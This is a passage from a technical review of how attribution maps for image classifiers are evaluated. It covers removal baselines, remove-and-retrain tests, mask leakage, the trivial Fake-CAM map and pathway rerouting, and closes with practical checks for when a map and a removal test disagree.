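In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) generalize this to all linear models. Input × gradient, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE all give the best possible deletion score with a zero baseline. They conclude that with added noise, the best methods are the gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over several noisy copies of the image.

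The noise half of the proof has a sign error. In the example, noise with a positive mean raises the score to 9.5 if it goes into x1 and to 8.5 if it goes into x2. Lower scores are better in a deletion test, so starting with x2 would give the better result, contrary to the gradient's order. The result holds if the noise has a negative mean, and in the example it also holds if one compares the size of the change regardless of direction.

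The ranking also depends on whether the noise is added to a value or replaces it. Replacing each value with noise around 0.5 lowers the score by 1.5 for x1 and by 4.5 for x2, which ranks them in the same order as zeroing does. The noise baselines in the paper's experiments replace pixels, so the proof does not directly explain their results. It does show that two reasonable tests can rank methods differently, even on a model simple enough to check by hand.

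### Eleven baselines on one ResNet

Picard and colleagues tested more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet50 with over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. Their 11 baselines included black, average colours, noise, shuffled pixels and images with scrambled frequencies. The methods' deletion rankings changed so much between baselines that an experimenter could favour a particular method by choice of baseline.

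The insertion ranking was much more stable, but a ranking can be stable because every version of the test has the same fault. Insertion begins with an image that is entirely baseline, which is unlike anything in the training set. Picard and colleagues used the network's internal features to measure how far each partly restored image was from the nearest training image. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from images that were far out of distribution. They suspect that, whatever the baseline, the insertion score favors the map that makes the image resemble the training data in the fewest steps. On a vision transformer, the insertion ranking was slightly less stable.

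For deletion the figures were reversed, with 80% of the score coming from images close to the training data. This is partly because the deletion curve is high at the start, when the photograph is almost complete, so most of the area under it is there. The quick fall that gives a map a good score may still be the network's reaction to the filling.

A good baseline should remove information while keeping the image similar to the network's training images. None of the 11 baselines did both well, and those that removed more information also pushed the images further out of distribution. When Picard and colleagues gave the network images made only of baseline, it confidently predicted a class for most of them.

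They therefore propose computing a separate baseline image for each network. They optimize the image to bring all the activations feeding the last layer as close to zero as possible, so that only the layer's added constants determine the class scores. The image must also have the same mix of coarse and fine detail as an average photograph, which keeps it fairly natural. This baseline balanced the two requirements better than the other 11 did.

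The paper acknowledges that the search may not find the best image. The search also sets activations to zero for the whole baseline image, so a piece of that image may not be neutral when it replaces a horse's head. The measure of strangeness may also favour the new baseline, because both depend on the network's internal features. Most importantly, a better compromise isn't evidence that the ranking is more correct. Testing that would require networks whose relevant regions are known.

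### Retraining after removal

Training a network on masked images makes them familiar to it. Remove and retrain (ROAR), which Hooker and colleagues proposed in 2018, deletes the top-ranked pixels from every image, trains a new network on the altered images and measures its accuracy. A large fall in accuracy suggests that the map found the important pixels.

Retraining takes a lot of computation, since each method and each amount of removal needs its own training run. It also tests a different network from the one the map describes. If a horse classifier relied on a watermark and every watermark was removed before retraining, the new network could learn to recognise horses by their heads. Its accuracy might hardly fall, even though the map had correctly identified what the old network used.

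Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) found in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* that the shape of the mask can reveal the class. In their example, a network decides whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A perfect map marks the object, so ROAR blacks out the left side of some images and the right side of the others. A network retrained on these images can then get every answer right from the position of the black area, so ROAR gives the map a very poor score.

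They separate the information in the picture from the information in the mask with an identity from information theory:

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

C is the class, M is the mask and x′ is the image after removal and filling. I stands for mutual information, which is how much one thing reveals about another, and the bar means "given that we already know". The left side largely determines how accurate the new network can be. The test should measure the first term on the right, which is how much the remaining pixels reveal about the class beyond what the mask reveals.

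In the left-or-right example with equally common classes, the remaining pixels contain no information about the class, so the first term is 0. The mask identifies the class, which is worth 1 bit. The black pixels show the mask, so knowing it adds nothing to the image and the last term is 0. The total is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit, enough for perfect accuracy. If the filling hid the mask perfectly, the last term would be 1 and the total would correctly be 0. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) also describes how retrained networks can exploit this link between masks and labels.

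The mask-trained network of Jain and colleagues avoids this leak because its training masks were random and so unrelated to the class, but it is still a different network from the original.

### Fillings that hide the mask

Rong and colleagues turned their analysis into a test called remove and debias (ROAD). It fills the removed pixels with values interpolated from their surroundings plus a little noise, which makes the mask hard to detect. With this filling, they found that skipping the retraining hardly changed the results and saved up to 99% of the computation. The ranking of methods also depended less on whether the test removed the most or the least important pixels first.

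The shape of the mask still affects the result. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023), blurring the maps before the test lowered the average accuracy after removal in most comparisons, as did replacing each value with the largest one nearby. Lower accuracy counts as an improvement, but neither step uses the network, so neither can add information about its decision.

Blurring a noisy map adds no information, but it can make the existing information easier to use, as it did for integrated gradients in the grid tests by Rao and colleagues. A better score after blurring might therefore mean that the ranking improved, or only that the test gives compact masks better scores. Moving each mask to another part of the image without changing its shape would help distinguish between these explanations.

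A generative model can fill the gap with more realistic content, but it may restore the evidence that the test removed. Picard and colleagues discuss a network that recognises huskies by the snow around them. A faithful map ranks the snow first. When the test removes the snow, the generative model fills the gap with new snow, and the network still predicts "husky". If the test removes the dog instead, the model may fill that gap with snow too, which strengthens the evidence for "husky". In another example, a random mask and a structured one led to nearly the same reconstructed image, so two very different maps would get similar scores.

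This kind of filling is still useful for measuring what a patch adds to its surroundings, as Zintgraf and colleagues set out to do, but it is unsuitable for testing whether the network uses the background.

### Smaller changes and corrected outputs

*Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs* (Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper, 2024) proposes a test that changes every pixel by a tiny amount, in the direction that most damages the prediction, instead of removing pixels. The test then restores the original pixels in the order given by the attribution map and records how fast the class probability recovers. The image stays close to the original throughout. SmoothGrad did best of the 16 methods compared across 15 combinations of dataset and network.

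The test's design probably helped SmoothGrad. If each pixel changes by the same small amount ε, restoring pixel i raises the score by roughly ε times the size of its gradient. The best order for restoring pixels is therefore roughly by gradient size, and SmoothGrad averages gradients. The test seems to measure sensitivity well, but it gives little evidence of what would happen if the horse's head were not there.

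Sridhar and colleagues correct the class scores the network outputs, without changing the image or the network. Their method, MCal, replaces the list of scores z with W·z + b, where W is a table of weights and b is a list of constants. They choose W and b so that masked images get the same labels as the complete ones, using separate values for each amount of masking if possible. On brain scans, LIME's top-ranked regions preserved the network's confidence better after this correction.

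MCal takes little compute and doesn't need access to the network's internals. But it is trained to recover the original label even when the mask covers the tumour, so it could partly cancel out a real effect of removing the tumour. MCal has few adjustable values, which reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it.

### Combining both removal orders

Removing the least important pixels first produces the same images as insertion, in reverse. Bluecher et al. (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, combine insertion and deletion into the symmetric relevance gain, the same difference that Møller and colleagues used to score Ra-NEM:

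SRG = insertion AUC − deletion AUC

Subtracting the deletion AUC from the insertion AUC cancels any effect of the baseline that is the same in both orders. For example, suppose a map has an insertion AUC of 0.8 and a deletion AUC of 0.3. If a different baseline lowers the probability of every masked image by 0.1, the AUCs become 0.7 and 0.2, but their difference is still 0.5. Bluecher et al. report consistent rankings across 40 ways of filling the removed pixels.

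Picard and colleagues could not confirm this. They tested 12 attribution methods with 10 baselines, and the SRG ranking still depended on the baseline. They think the results differ because the earlier study lacked baselines that remove a lot of information. Another likely reason is that a baseline affects the two removal orders differently. Important pixels tend to form compact regions surrounded by unimportant ones, so the two orders produce masks of different shapes, and subtraction cannot cancel the CNN's reaction to those shapes.

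### Fake-CAM

Some tests give excellent scores to maps that explain nothing. One is average drop, the percentage by which the network's confidence falls after one multiplies the image by the map to darken it, as Ahmed and Syfullah did. A related measure, average increase, counts how often the confidence rises. In *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*, Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021) built Fake-CAM to exploit both measures. This map is 0 in the top-left corner and 1 everywhere else, so multiplying by it leaves the photograph almost unchanged.

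These are the results for VGG-16 on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, in percent:

| Map | Average drop (lower is better) | Average increase (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake-CAM | 0.15 | 45.5 | 32.9 | 35.7 |
| Score-CAM | 26.1 | 24.8 | 9.5 | 47.0 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 32.9 | 20.1 | 8.8 | 36.6 |
| Grad-CAM | 66.4 | 5.9 | 11.1 | 19.6 |

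Fake-CAM wins easily on the first two measures. It does poorly on deletion because its map gives nearly every pixel the same value, which provides no useful order for removing them. Insertion is less reliable, since Fake-CAM beats Grad-CAM on it by a wide margin. On ResNet-50, however, Fake-CAM came last on both deletion and insertion.

To fix this, Poppi and colleagues combine average drop with two other scores. One measures how little of the image the map covers, and the other measures how similar the map stays when it is recomputed on the darkened image. They take the harmonic mean of the three scores, which is close to zero if any one of them is. Fake-CAM's map covers the whole image, so its combined score is 0.01.

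Nieradzik and colleagues object to the combined score because a smaller map is not always better, and a network that uses a whole landscape should get a large map. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) reports that another trivial map can get a good combined score.

### Pathway rerouting

A map can also get a high insertion score by making the network reach the right label in a different way, which Zhang and McMillan (2025) call pathway rerouting in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*. They searched directly for the maps with the highest insertion scores by optimizing five nested masks of increasing size and averaging them. On ImageNet, these maps reached an insertion AUC of 0.729 with VGG16 and 0.849 with ResNet50, compared with 0.453 and 0.563 for Grad-CAM.

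To find out how the network reached its label, they looked at the channels of its last feature maps:

1. They ran the network on the complete photograph and switched off the channel whose loss lowered the class probability most.
2. They repeated this until the probability had fallen below half of its original value.
3. They ran the insertion test again with all of these channels switched off.
4. They divided the new insertion AUC by the old one.

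If the network uses the same channels for the restored pixels as for the complete photograph, the ratio should be low. It was between 0.36 and 0.46 for the established methods with reasonable insertion scores. For the optimized maps it was 0.79 with VGG16 and 0.82 with ResNet50, so they kept most of their score without the channels that had supported the original label. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen channels had almost no effect on any method.

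In another test, masks optimized for completely black images made the CNNs predict the requested class in 93% to 100% of cases. The images contained no objects, so the evidence must have come from the pattern of the mask itself.

Part of the high ratio could have a simpler cause. If a mask raises the class score far above the scores of other classes, the probability can stay near 1 even after the class score drops a lot. Zhang and McMillan also concede that switching channels off puts the network in an unnatural state, and that no particular ratio separates a faithful map from a rerouted one. But the optimized maps also produced activations much further from the original ones, and the black images are hard to explain without rerouting.

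The result is a reason for caution about maps made to score well, but it doesn't show that Grad-CAM or RISE reroute anything. Extremal perturbation, which also optimizes masks, had ordinary ratios of 0.37 and 0.41, perhaps because its masks must be smooth. The comparison did not include Ra-NEM, which also trains on a removal test and would be worth checking.

Zhang and McMillan also prevented most of the rerouting by blocking any search step that would move an internal activation further from its value on the complete photograph. The strictest version of this rule lowered the ratio to 0.36 and 0.42 and the success rate on black images to 0.1%. Its insertion AUC was 0.512 with VGG16 and 0.590 with ResNet50, still above Grad-CAM's, but only maps that relied on rerouting scored much higher.

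### When a map and a removal test disagree

Suppose a map of the horse photograph leaves the grass blank, but blacking out a patch of grass lowers the probability of "horse" from 0.9 to 0.3. Either the network uses the grass and the map failed to show it, or the network reacted to the black patch itself.

The quickest check is to repeat the test with other baselines. If the probability stays near 0.9 with blur, the average colour and noise, the black fill probably caused the drop. The baselines should differ in kind, because blur and realistic inpainting can both leave the original evidence in place, and their agreement would then prove little. It also helps to run the network on an image made only of the baseline. If the network labels that image confidently, the baseline is a poor stand-in for missing information. The experimenter should choose the baselines before seeing the results, because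 the choice can easily favour one method.

The new label also helps, as it did in Kelly and Chockler's examples. A change to "cow" suggests that the CNN lost evidence, while a change to "crossword puzzle" suggests that it reacted to the squares.

The next check is to cover other areas with masks of the same size. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) does this with random masks on VGG-16, because both lost information and isolated pixels can make the score fall. The masks should also have the same shape, since scattered squares create many more artificial edges than one compact patch. If ten such masks elsewhere in the background lower the probability to 0.35 on average, only 0.05 of the fall is specific to the grass. If the probability stays at 0.85, the grass probably matters and the map is probably wrong.

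If the map marks the head but covering the head changes nothing, the legs alone may be enough for the CNN to assign the label. The experimenter should therefore cover the head and legs together before rejecting the map.

If the answer is still unclear, one can train a second network of the same design on randomly masked images, compute a new map for it, and repeat the removal test. If blacking out the grass has no effect on the second network, the original network's reaction was probably missingness bias, although the second network may have learned to rely less on grass. Training several networks with and without masks would show whether the difference is consistent. If the grass matters in all of them, and with every baseline, it is much harder to defend a map that leaves the grass blank.
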